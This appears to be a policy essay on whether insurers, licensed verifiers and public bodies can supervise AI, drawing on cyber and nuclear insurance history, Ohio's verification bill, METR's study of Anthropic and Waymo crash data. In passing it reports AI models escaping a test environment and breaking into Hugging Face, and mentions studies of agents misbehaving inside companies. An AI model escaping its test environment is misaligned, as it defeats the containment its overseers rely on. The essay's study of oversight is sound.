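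An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm that falls outside the policy. Even when the policy covers the harm, defeating a lawsuit may cost the insurer less than preventing the injury. Trout cites research on insurers that cover employers against claims by their staff. It found that these insurers mostly advised employers on how to avoid being sued, and much less on how to create a healthy workplace.

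### Electricity, anaesthesia and nuclear power

Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, a precedent that Trout and colleagues want AI insurers to follow. The laboratory tests electrical products against safety standards and certifies those that pass. Because insurers shared one laboratory, none of them had to worry that its research would help a competitor. They also paid for much of the damage themselves, since fire policies cover burnt buildings.

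Ben-Shahar and Logue add that the insurance industry developed many of the fire standards that builders, courts and lawmakers later accepted. This is good evidence that insurers can create useful rules. It is harder to say how many fires insurers prevented, because wiring and firefighting were also improving, and public inspectors enforced the standards once they became law. AIUC, Trout's employer, has an interest in the comparison because it sells certification against its own AI standard.

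According to Trout and colleagues, the Closed Claims Project turned American insurers' pooled malpractice data on anaesthesia into best practices that helped bring about a sharp fall in deaths, while insurance became easier to get. Such deaths are rare, so a single hospital would struggle to find a pattern, but insurers' files brought together cases from many hospitals.

Insurers deserve only part of the credit for that improvement. The anaesthetists' professional society ran the project, and monitors that measure the oxygen in a patient's blood came into wide use in the same period. The insurers' clearest contribution was the claims data. AI insurers could also pool their claims data if they were willing.

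American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), an investor-owned insurer, was already providing liability cover to nuclear operators when the Three Mile Island reactor partly melted down in 1979. Its inspectors did not prevent that accident, though they may have prevented others. Afterwards operators realised that an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and gives their owners report cards.

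An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect what the operator pays. INPO relies mainly on peer pressure, but it has used stronger methods. According to Trout, it got two senior executives at one plant owner dismissed by passing damaging information to the government's nuclear regulator.

Trout's later article, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen more than tenfold, "in no small part thanks to insurers". His earlier article supports a more modest claim. INPO, which is not an insurer, runs its own inspections alongside ANI's, and the regulator can revoke an operator's licence if peer pressure fails. Trout also cites the argument that the constant threat of stricter regulation kept the system working. Insurance made INPO membership hard to refuse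 and attached a price to poor inspection results, but nobody can say how much of the fall would have happened without it.

Nuclear operators could also cooperate more easily than AI developers can. Most American electricity companies then had regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by telling another operator about a faulty valve. AI developers compete for the same customers and may regard their safety methods as trade secrets.

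Studies that follow individual customers give better evidence of cause than these histories. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were safer than average to begin with, and became 30% safer under monitoring. Another study found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Research on pollution is similarly mixed. Insurance seems to have reduced catastrophic accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, but in some cases it made frequent, minor pollution worse.

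### What happened in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is a closer precedent for AI, because it also required insurers to judge complicated, fast-changing software that criminals attack. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, trace the market back to a 2002 California law that made companies report breaches of personal data. Customers who learned of a breach could sue, and companies wanted cover for the legal costs. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to help the market grow. Officials hoped insurers would use their claims data to learn which defences worked, then reward policyholders for adopting them.

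Schwarcz and Wolff say this did not happen. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. For example, a company can truthfully say that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) even if an attacker could get in through an old account that still needs only a password.

Because insurers could not measure security well, most based premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on security often paid the same as one that didn't. Some cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that customers learned from the usual method that better defences would not save them money. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they add that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep assessments light.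 Insurers with more accurate methods available kept using questionnaires to avoid upsetting clients.

Insurers also failed to learn as much as they could from their own claims. After an attack, the insurer often provides lawyers to oversee the investigation. These lawyers sometimes don't want a record of which safeguards were in place, because people suing the company could use it as evidence. Trout agrees that this happens, and says lawyers have even prevented investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. This helps the company defend itself in court, but makes it more likely to suffer the same attack again.

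Insurance may also have encouraged some of the attacks. Avraham and Porat (2023) argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* that when insurers pay ransoms to hackers, they help fund more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, which increase demand for insurance. Kidnap insurers face the same danger, but Trout reports that they have made serious efforts to contain it. Scholars credit this partly to the small number of firms in that market, which makes common rules easier to follow.

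In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, surprised cyber insurers. They doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Schwarcz and Wolff take this as proof of how little insurers understood the risk. Trout blames the pandemic for the heavy losses of 2020 and 2021 and points to 2017, when claims came to only 32.4% of premiums even though the NotPetya attack cost insurers about $3 billion.

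Trout's explanation is incomplete if the surge began in 2019, before the pandemic. The 2017 figure is also evidence of profit rather than safety. If an insurer doubled its premiums and its customers suffered just as many attacks, claims would halve as a share of premiums. Trout accepts that such figures are weak evidence of whether insurers price individual customers accurately.

His case is better on what insurers have done since. They scan customers' systems and have agreed on requiring certain controls, such as multi-factor authentication and software that detects attacks on individual computers. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers require such controls, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which ones work best.

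Public evidence that these requirements have reduced claims is hard to find. A fair test would compare similar companies whose insurers did and did not require multi-factor authentication. Simply comparing companies that use it with those that don't would not be enough, because careful companies may adopt it without being told to and may be safer in other ways. Without a fair test, the cyber record shows that insurers can spread a few simple controls, but not that insurance makes companies safer.

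Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurance "almost certainly won't" make AI safer. They want governments to require incident reports, audits and tests early, and note that Congress did not pass a law requiring reports of cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, 20 years after California's law. But they expect insurers to manage some AI risks well, such as crashes of driverless cars, and note that insurers have sold narrow performance guarantees for years. Both involve frequent, visible failures that an insurer can count.

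### Trout's conditions

In a 2025 article, Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. Insurance can reduce harm only if companies would take too little care without it and the insurer has both the means and the motive to change what they do. The table summarizes his conditions and applies them to the few companies that build frontier models and the many businesses that use AI products.

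| Condition | Frontier developers | Ordinary deployers |
|---|---|---|
| Companies take too little care without insurance | Probably, for disasters that harm outsiders | Partly, since customers punish mistakes they notice |
| Customers are large enough to be worth inspecting | Yes | Only the biggest |
| Liability is clear and strict, so preventing harm beats fighting lawsuits | Mostly not | In simple cases, such as a false refund promise |
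| Losses appear soon and have a traceable cause | Uncertain | Often, for visible errors |
| The insurer knowingly covers the risk and could lose heavily | No, because exclusions and limits remove the largest losses | Only under affirmative cover, and limits are often low |
| The insurer specialises in the industry, ideally as a mutual | No mutual exists | Some specialists exist |
| The insurer keeps the benefit of its own safety work | Only if few insurers share the market | Rarely, because insurers compete |

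Whether the first condition holds depends on who gets hurt. If a chatbot keeps giving customers wrong answers, they complain or leave, so the company has a reason to fix the problem even without an insurer. People harmed by a model that escapes from a test cannot punish its developer by taking their business elsewhere. Trout therefore expects insurers to make the most difference to catastrophes that harm outsiders. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine learning researchers said that AI safety research should have a higher priority, though this does not measure how much care developers take.

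He may underestimate how much ordinary deployers could improve. A bank's customers may not realise that its voice agent gave them bad advice, and so cannot punish the bank for it. An insurer that tests the agent could find errors that customers miss.

The cost of inspection is a bigger obstacle for these businesses. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. An insurer that charges a bank $26,400 a year cannot afford to send engineers to study the bank's AI agent. It could still require a cap on the agent's payments and check automatically that the cap is in place, much as cyber insurers scan for weak passwords and missing updates.

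Liability law affects what an insurer asks of the companies it covers. Under a negligence rule, a company usually avoids liability if it is as careful as the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry would want the worst companies to catch up, but research that raised the general standard could make all its other customers easier to sue. Strict liability removes this problem because a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful its competitors are. But Geistfeld warns that it can also make insurance much more expensive.

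Insurers also need to know that they are covering a risk. They can do reasonably well with little data if they have considered the danger in advance. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which Trout says was roughly right. A government report at the time estimated one per 20,000 years. But insurers covered terrorism before September 11, 2001 without considering an attack on that scale. Silent cover for AI puts them in a similar position.

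When insurers enter a new market, they usually sell small policies and learn about the risk from claims. Trout argues that an insurer facing a multibillion-dollar loss cannot wait for a claim, so it has to study the risk and demand precautions before anything goes wrong. But insurers normally avoid such losses through exclusions and low limits, and then they have no reason to do either.

This is why Trout proposes a limit of at least about $2 billion for the catastrophe cover he wants to make compulsory for frontier developers. He contrasts this with a law that would require many developers and deployers to buy general AI cover with limits of about $100 million. Under that law, insurers could sell ordinary policies with little inspection, and the biggest developers would use captives.

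The existing market could not supply the policies Trout wants. From his conversations with insurers, he expects a few to offer limits of a few hundred million dollars, for annual premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit. He thinks probably no insurer would sell limits well above $500 million. Developers would have to form a mutual, or the government would have to make insurers share the risk through a joint company, as insurers do in ANI. Frontier developers have the most room for improvement but meet few of the other conditions, most of which would require government action. Ordinary deployers can already buy cover from insurers that can enforce basic controls, but a thorough inspection will seldom be worth its cost.

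### What a crude price can do

Trout also replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that even if insurers cannot tell careful companies from careless ones, they can charge more to companies that are more active. Economists distinguish care, such as how safely somebody drives each mile, from activity, such as how many miles they drive. A premium that rises with activity can discourage excessive activity even if it does not depend on how careful the company is.

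Suppose an insurer charges every bank ten cents per conversation with a voice agent. Banks will stop using the agent for tasks worth less to them than the extra ten cents, and fewer conversations mean fewer errors. But a bank that halves its agent's error rate still pays ten cents per conversation, so the price gives it no reason to make the agent more accurate. Trout accepts this limit, and notes that insurers can still refuse to cover anyone who lacks certain protections.

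The argument works only if the premium rises with the risky activity. Cyber insurers often charge by revenue, so a bank could run another million conversations without paying more that year. Revenue is an even poorer guide to a frontier developer's risk. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and tests bring in no revenue. An insurer would have to base the premium on something more closely tied to the risk, such as how much computing power the developer's agents use, including in tests.

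The premium also has to be large enough to affect the company's decisions. At 6% to 10% of the policy limit, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which is unlikely to slow a company that has committed about $750 billion to computing. Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently even if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. At the same rates, a $20 billion policy would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year. That might be enough, but Trout expects insurers to sell far less cover.

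## Whether public bodies and licensed verifiers can supervise AI

Insurers have no power over uninsured companies and little stake in the largest AI losses, so those risks need another supervisor. Governments could check AI systems with their own staff or license private organisations to do it.

A public body or licensed verifier supervising AI needs powers and skills like those of a restaurant inspector, who has the legal power to enter a kitchen uninvited, access to the fridges, the training to recognise unsafe food, and the authority to close the restaurant. Inspectors who had to wait for an invitation would mostly see kitchens cleaned for the visit, and if they could only write reports, they would depend on customers to read them.

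### Frontier laws, licensed verifiers and the EU's duties

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires companies that build frontier models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. These duties begin in January 2027. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, but neither state licenses AI auditors, so a developer that needs an audit can hire someone whose methods no public body has approved.

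The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would have the state's attorney general license private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant would submit a plan that names the risks it wants to verify, such as injuries from delivery robots, and proposes a definition of acceptable risk with measurable targets. If the attorney general found the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry, the applicant would get a licence for those risks only. Companies wouldn't have to use a verifier, but a company whose system passed would gain protection from some lawsuits.

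The Ohio House's *House Bill 628* page lists committee hearings only in March 2026. Witnesses in favour included Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS study, and Greg Allen of CSIS's Wadhwani AI Center. California's SB 813 and a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, contain versions of the same idea.

Connecticut has enacted an AI law, SB 5. Tech Jack Solutions' *Connecticut Passes First US Law Requiring Independent AI Model Verification* reported that the bill provided for up to five approved verifiers, and Nemko Digital described the programme as a pilot. The word "Requiring" in the Tech Jack Solutions title is misleading, at least for frontier models. The law firm Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* notes that SB 5 does not require developers of these models to produce safety plans, model evaluations or transparency reports.

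The European Union's AI Act covers every provider of a high-risk system. Most providers will assess their own compliance, and only certain products, such as some medical devices, need approval from an outside body. National authorities have stronger powers than the American schemes offer. They will be able to demand documents and training data, and source code if they cannot judge a system without it.

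| Design | Who must comply | What the supervisor can see | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans and incident reports | A new state office | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Ohio's House Bill 628 | Only companies that seek verification | Whatever the verifier's approved plan requires | Private verifiers with a state licence | Loss of verification and the legal protection that comes with it |
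| EU duties for high-risk systems | Every provider and business user | Documents, data and, if necessary, source code | Mostly the provider, then national authorities | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and removal from the market |

The EU has the strongest design on paper for supervising AI, but it has postponed the resulting duties until December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Without an agreed standard for adequate testing, authorities would have struggled to decide whether a company had tested its system enough.

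Ohio's bill avoids this delay by letting each verifier propose its own standard, but this gives a private applicant the first say on how much risk the public should accept. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a British parliamentary committee instead wants ministers to decide which risks are acceptable, because they answer to Parliament. The UK's AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the rules.

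Public bodies also need money to hire people who understand frontier models. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story published by WSOC-TV, puts the US federal AI institute's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a moderately deep audit of one frontier developer costs $1 million or more. The American institute could pay for at most about ten a year, if it spent its whole budget on them. The British institute has more money, but it relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

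### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best recent example of what outsiders can learn comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and whether AI was the cause. The answer matters to supervisors because faster progress makes their tests outdated sooner. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI.

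METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement, based on a combined index of benchmarks, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

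Outsiders would have found this harder to establish from public models alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company knew internally. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development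 amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An earlier METR review (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey with too few respondents. An insurer relying only on a questionnaire could not have discovered any of this.

However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and say whether findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, and METR itself thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

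Redactions have sometimes been less extensive. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions except where the report noted otherwise. The pilot was about the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies, while the later study was about what makes research faster, which is very valuable information to competitors.

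Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a good argument against publication, but a weaker one against showing the evidence in confidence to a public body that doesn't build AI.

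On November 27, Liam Byrne, chair of the British committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), giving much the same reasons as McCandlish. Byrne (2026) replied that day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent a parliamentary committee from seeing it privately.

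METR had access and skilled staff, but it had no legal power and could not impose penalties. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. This makes METR more independent than an auditor paid by developers. But it studied Anthropic at the company's invitation, using data the company provided, and another developer could decline. The regulator that the British committee wants could require independent verification of a developer's safety claims, and could pause training or suspend a service if the developer could not control the risks.

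The study also suggests that money isn't always the main obstacle. It took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. Even the American institute could afford many studies of that size if it had the right to carry them out.

Licensed verifiers might not tell the public more than METR did. Ohio's bill requires each verifier to file an annual report that lists the systems it has verified, but the verifier only has to give results in aggregate. It may also redact trade secrets and competitively sensitive information. CSIS recommends licensing because insurers cannot see whether their customers' safeguards exist. An insurer in Ohio would learn from the public report that a delivery robot had passed, but not whether it had passed easily. The insurer would have to make the customer hand over the full results to find that out.

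### Who chooses the verifier

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor who favours strict liability for AI developers, objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones. He compares them to the issuers of mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, who paid agencies to rate their bonds and could switch agencies if they expected a poor rating. The official American inquiry into the crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006.

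Leniency would also reduce the advantage that careful companies are supposed to gain from verification. Suppose half of firms are careful, with expected losses of 2,000 a year each, and half are careless, with expected losses of 10,000. If a strict verifier passes only the careful firms, they pay premiums of 2,000 instead of the overall average of 6,000. If a lenient verifier also passes half of the careless firms, the average loss among verified firms is about 4,667, and the careful firms pay that much.

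Ohio's bill includes several defences against this. A verifier must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry to get a licence, and it loses the licence if a material change compromises that independence. The attorney general must write conflict-of-interest rules covering verifiers' funding, revenue and boards. The attorney general must also revoke a verifier's licence if a system it verified causes a material harm of the type the verifier was supposed to prevent. Credit rating agencies faced no such automatic penalty when their bond ratings proved wrong.

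The bill is weaker than this list suggests, because it does not stop a developer from choosing and paying its own verifier. The attorney general could use the conflict-of-interest rules to restrict such payments, but does not have to. The bill bars members of the state's AI advisory council from owning shares in AI companies and from working for a developer or verifier for a year after they leave, but it sets no equivalent limits for the people who do the verifying.

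The threat of losing a licence is too harsh on verifiers that approve many systems and too weak a deterrent against rare disasters. Suppose a verifier approves 100 systems, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a material harm. Even if that is an acceptable level of risk, the verifier has a 63% chance of facing revocation within a year. The attorney general can let it correct the problem instead if the public interest requires this, and would probably have to do so often. For rare disasters, the threat may come far too late, because a lenient verifier that let the yearly chance of a catastrophe double from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 could still expect to keep its licence for centuries.

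A verifier can also weaken its tests before anyone approves the change. It has to notify the attorney general in writing, but it may use the new tests as soon as it does. The attorney general then has six months to reject them, and the verifier has another 30 days to revise its plan. During those seven months, a company could pass an inadequate test and get the same legal protection as one that passed the old test. The drafters allowed this because AI changes quickly and a verifier may need to add a test for a new attack within days. They could have kept that benefit by allowing stricter tests immediately and requiring approval before looser ones take effect.

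Limiting the number of verifiers, as Connecticut's programme does, would not by itself stop AI companies from choosing a lenient one. Three agencies dominated the bond-rating market before 2008, and issuers could still choose whichever offered the best rating.

A better remedy is to take the choice of verifier away from the company. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once,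 and chimney smoke is easier to remeasure than an AI agent's behaviour. But an attorney general could copy all three changes by collecting fees from developers, assigning verifiers and having a second team repeat a sample of their tests.

Insurers might also push verifiers to be rigorous. According to CSIS, American fire insurers grade how well each community enforces its building code and use those grades in setting prices. AI insurers could grade verifiers in a similar way. If one verifier's customers kept making more claims than another's, insurers could stop giving discounts for its approval, and developers would have less reason to choose it. This works only if insurers pay when a verified system causes harm, and Ohio's bill would reduce those payments.

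### What a liability shield does to insurance

Ohio's bill gives verified companies a "rebuttable presumption against liability". If a verified system injures somebody or damages property, and the verifier had a licence for that kind of risk, the court starts by assuming that the company is not liable. To overcome this presumption, the victim must show by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil courts normally require, that the company caused the injury through one of a list of serious failings. The list includes reckless misconduct, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks and ignoring corrections the verifier ordered.

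Ordinary carelessness is not on the list. Suppose a delivery company carelessly sends a verified robot down a crowded street, where it knocks over a pedestrian. If the company was not reckless, had told the verifier the truth and had kept to its conditions, the pedestrian would probably lose, even if a reasonable company would have chosen another route. The verifier might lose its licence because of the accident, but the pedestrian would still face the presumption, which depends on whether the system had a licensed verifier's approval when the injury happened.

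The shield would not have helped Air Canada, because Jake Moffatt lost only money. It also would not protect a bank whose voice agent gives bad financial advice, or a developer facing a copyright or defamation claim. Even companies with the shield would want insurance for such claims, for legal fees, and for lawsuits in states that have no such law.

For injuries and property damage, the shield could make insurance easier to get, whereas Geistfeld expects strict liability to make it harder. An insurer that would refuse to cover delivery robots because it couldn't predict the verdicts might agree to cover the robots if most lawsuits failed.

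However, cheaper cover would come partly at the victims' expense. Suppose a company's robots cause $1 million of injuries a year that it would normally have to pay for, and the shield defeats 80% of the claims by value. The insurer's expected payments would fall to $200,000, and victims would bear the other $800,000. The premium would fall sharply without the robots becoming any safer, and the company would have less reason to buy a policy.

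The shield also weakens the insurer as a supervisor. Suppose a speed limiter costs $30,000 a year and would prevent $50,000 of those injuries. Without the shield, the insurer could offer a $40,000 discount for installing it, and both sides would gain. With the shield, the limiter would save the insurer only $10,000, so the insurer would lose money on any discount large enough to cover the limiter's cost. The company would install the limiter only if the verifier required it. Insurers would also lose much of their reason to avoid lenient verifiers, because a lenient verifier's approval would defeat a claim as well as a strict one's.

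It could even create a new accumulation risk. If a verifier lost its licence, the presumption would not apply to later injuries from any system it had approved. If an insurer had priced hundreds of policies on the assumption that most claims would fail, those policies would all become underpriced on the same day.

Most of these effects are some way off. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission, which advises the state's lawmakers, expects the bill to affect very few civil cases in the near term. The shield would therefore help few companies soon, so few may volunteer for verification to get it. Customers and insurers might give companies a stronger incentive by requiring verification. Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance*, an AI-written summary of a March hearing, reports that a witness from the American Consumer Institute warned lawmakers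 against letting the voluntary scheme become mandatory in practice. Supporters of licensed verification may hope it does, since a voluntary scheme does not cover companies that choose not to join.

The Price-Anderson Act caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident and requires them to carry insurance. Ohio's bill does not require insurance. A legislature could offer verified AI companies a cap on damages, instead of a presumption that they owe nothing, if they carry insurance up to the cap. The insurer would then still pay for ordinary accidents and would have a reason to care which verifier had approved the system.

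## Driverless cars as a test of the three ideas

Drivers in most countries, and in nearly every American state, must carry liability insurance so that somebody can pay the people they injure. California also requires a company that runs driverless cars to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Driverless cars therefore already face a kind of requirement that most AI systems do not. They also have more loss data than any other AI system that acts without supervision. Most of it comes from Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet and runs about 4,000 driverless taxis in American cities.

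### What the crash record tells an insurer

Insurers judge human drivers largely by their claims. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re judged Waymo's software the same way, by counting liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin (Waymo, *New Swiss Re study*, 2024). People usually claim against whoever they think caused a crash, so claims are a rough measure of crashes that were Waymo's fault. For comparison, they used Swiss Re's records of human drivers, which cover more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have produced about 78 and 26 over the same distance.

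Two injury claims are normally too few to set a price on, but even a handful can be informative when the insurer knows the human rate well. If claims arrive independently, a fleet that has had two could have a true rate of about seven, which is still 73% below the human figure of 26. The study is much weaker evidence of what an average injury claim against Waymo costs, since both claims were still open.

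Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing cars full of expensive sensors with old cars and distracted drivers. They think the results mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The 2024 study also compared Waymo with 2018–2021 models that had such safety features, which partly addresses this objection. Waymo still had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than this group.

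Two larger studies have followed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund, published one in July 2026, and ConsumerAffairs described it in *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. Waymo produced the other, which covers more than ten times as many miles as the study with Swiss Re.

| Who produced it | Driverless miles | What it counts | Compared with human drivers |
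|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 88% fewer for property damage, 92% fewer for injuries |
| IIHS, July 2026 | About 50 million | Crashes that people would normally report to the police, whoever was at fault | 68% fewer overall, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo, data to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any reported injury, whoever was at fault | 82% fewer |

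In its own analysis, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo had raised the human figure to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate.

The percentage also depends heavily on how often human drivers crash. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, although its own rates in the two cities were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Human drivers crashed far more often in San Francisco. An insurer setting a price would care more about Waymo's own crash rate than about its improvement over human drivers.

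The IIHS study is the best check on Waymo's figures. Operators of driverless cars must report even minor scrapes to the federal government, so the researchers read 736 reports to find the more serious crashes. They judged that only 22% described crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which voluntarily discloses how many miles its cars drive, and they had to rely on its figure. Other companies don't have to disclose their mileage. A small error in Waymo's mileage would not change the conclusion. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, its crash rate would look about 9% too low, which could not explain a gap of 68%.

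A good record on familiar roads is weaker evidence about new ones. Actuaries often deal with this by credibility weighting, which blends a customer's own record with the rate for a wider group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the idea to driverless cars whose operating area changes. Suppose Waymo enters a city where human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and an insurer gives 80% weight to Waymo's record and 20% to the human rate:

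0.8 × 0.67 + 0.2 × 3.77 = 1.29

The insurer would then expect almost twice as many injury crashes as it would from Waymo's record alone. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so an insurer covering freeway driving should trust the record even less.

### A freeway ban without a crash

On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways as "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

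Waymo's liability insurer might not have heard about these incidents, because a near miss doesn't lead to a claim. The DMV could act on them because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate, and it could do so without shutting the company down. The agency added one restriction to the permit, and rides on city streets continued.

The DMV has no power outside California, but Waymo stopped its driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin on the same day. It had good reason to, since a software fault in one state is probably present in the others. The company also had most of what makes a system governable, including clear responsibility, control over updates and a way to take every car off the freeway at once.

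Stopping the cars worked better than repairing them. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. In June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, which for a software fault usually means updating them remotely. Its recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The rides resumed in July, and by November the cars were entering construction zones again. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the DMV now wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the DMV wanted to be 95% confident that the cars fail at no more than one closure in 1,000, it would need to see them handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake.

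All of Waymo's cars can share the same fault, whereas a human driver who misreads a construction sign doesn't make other drivers misread it. In December 2025 the company recalled about 3,000 cars after several passed school buses that were letting children on or off. It later recalled more than 3,000 because some drove into standing water, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

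For an insurer, the cost of such a fault depends on how quickly Waymo notices it. The company added 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). That is about 550,000 miles a day, or roughly one injury crash every three days at Waymo's usual rate. If an update made those crashes ten times as likely, the fleet would have about 26 of them in a week, but stopping the cars after a day would limit that to about four. Stopping the cars would help much less if a hacker made them all swerve at the same moment.

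### Half price for Tesla's automated miles

Waymo has the best safety evidence in the industry, but it doesn't publish what it pays for insurance. The clearest public discount is for a system with weaker evidence, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about 50% less per mile when FSD was on. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system, and a person has to pay attention and be ready to take over.

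The car sends Lemonade a record of which miles it drove with FSD on, so owners can't exaggerate. But Lemonade says on its website that it bases the discount on Tesla's data, which it takes to show that FSD miles are "twice as safe" as manual ones. Lemonade therefore relies on the manufacturer for the most important number. It does have its own money at stake, though, and the insurance claims it receives will eventually show whether Tesla was right.

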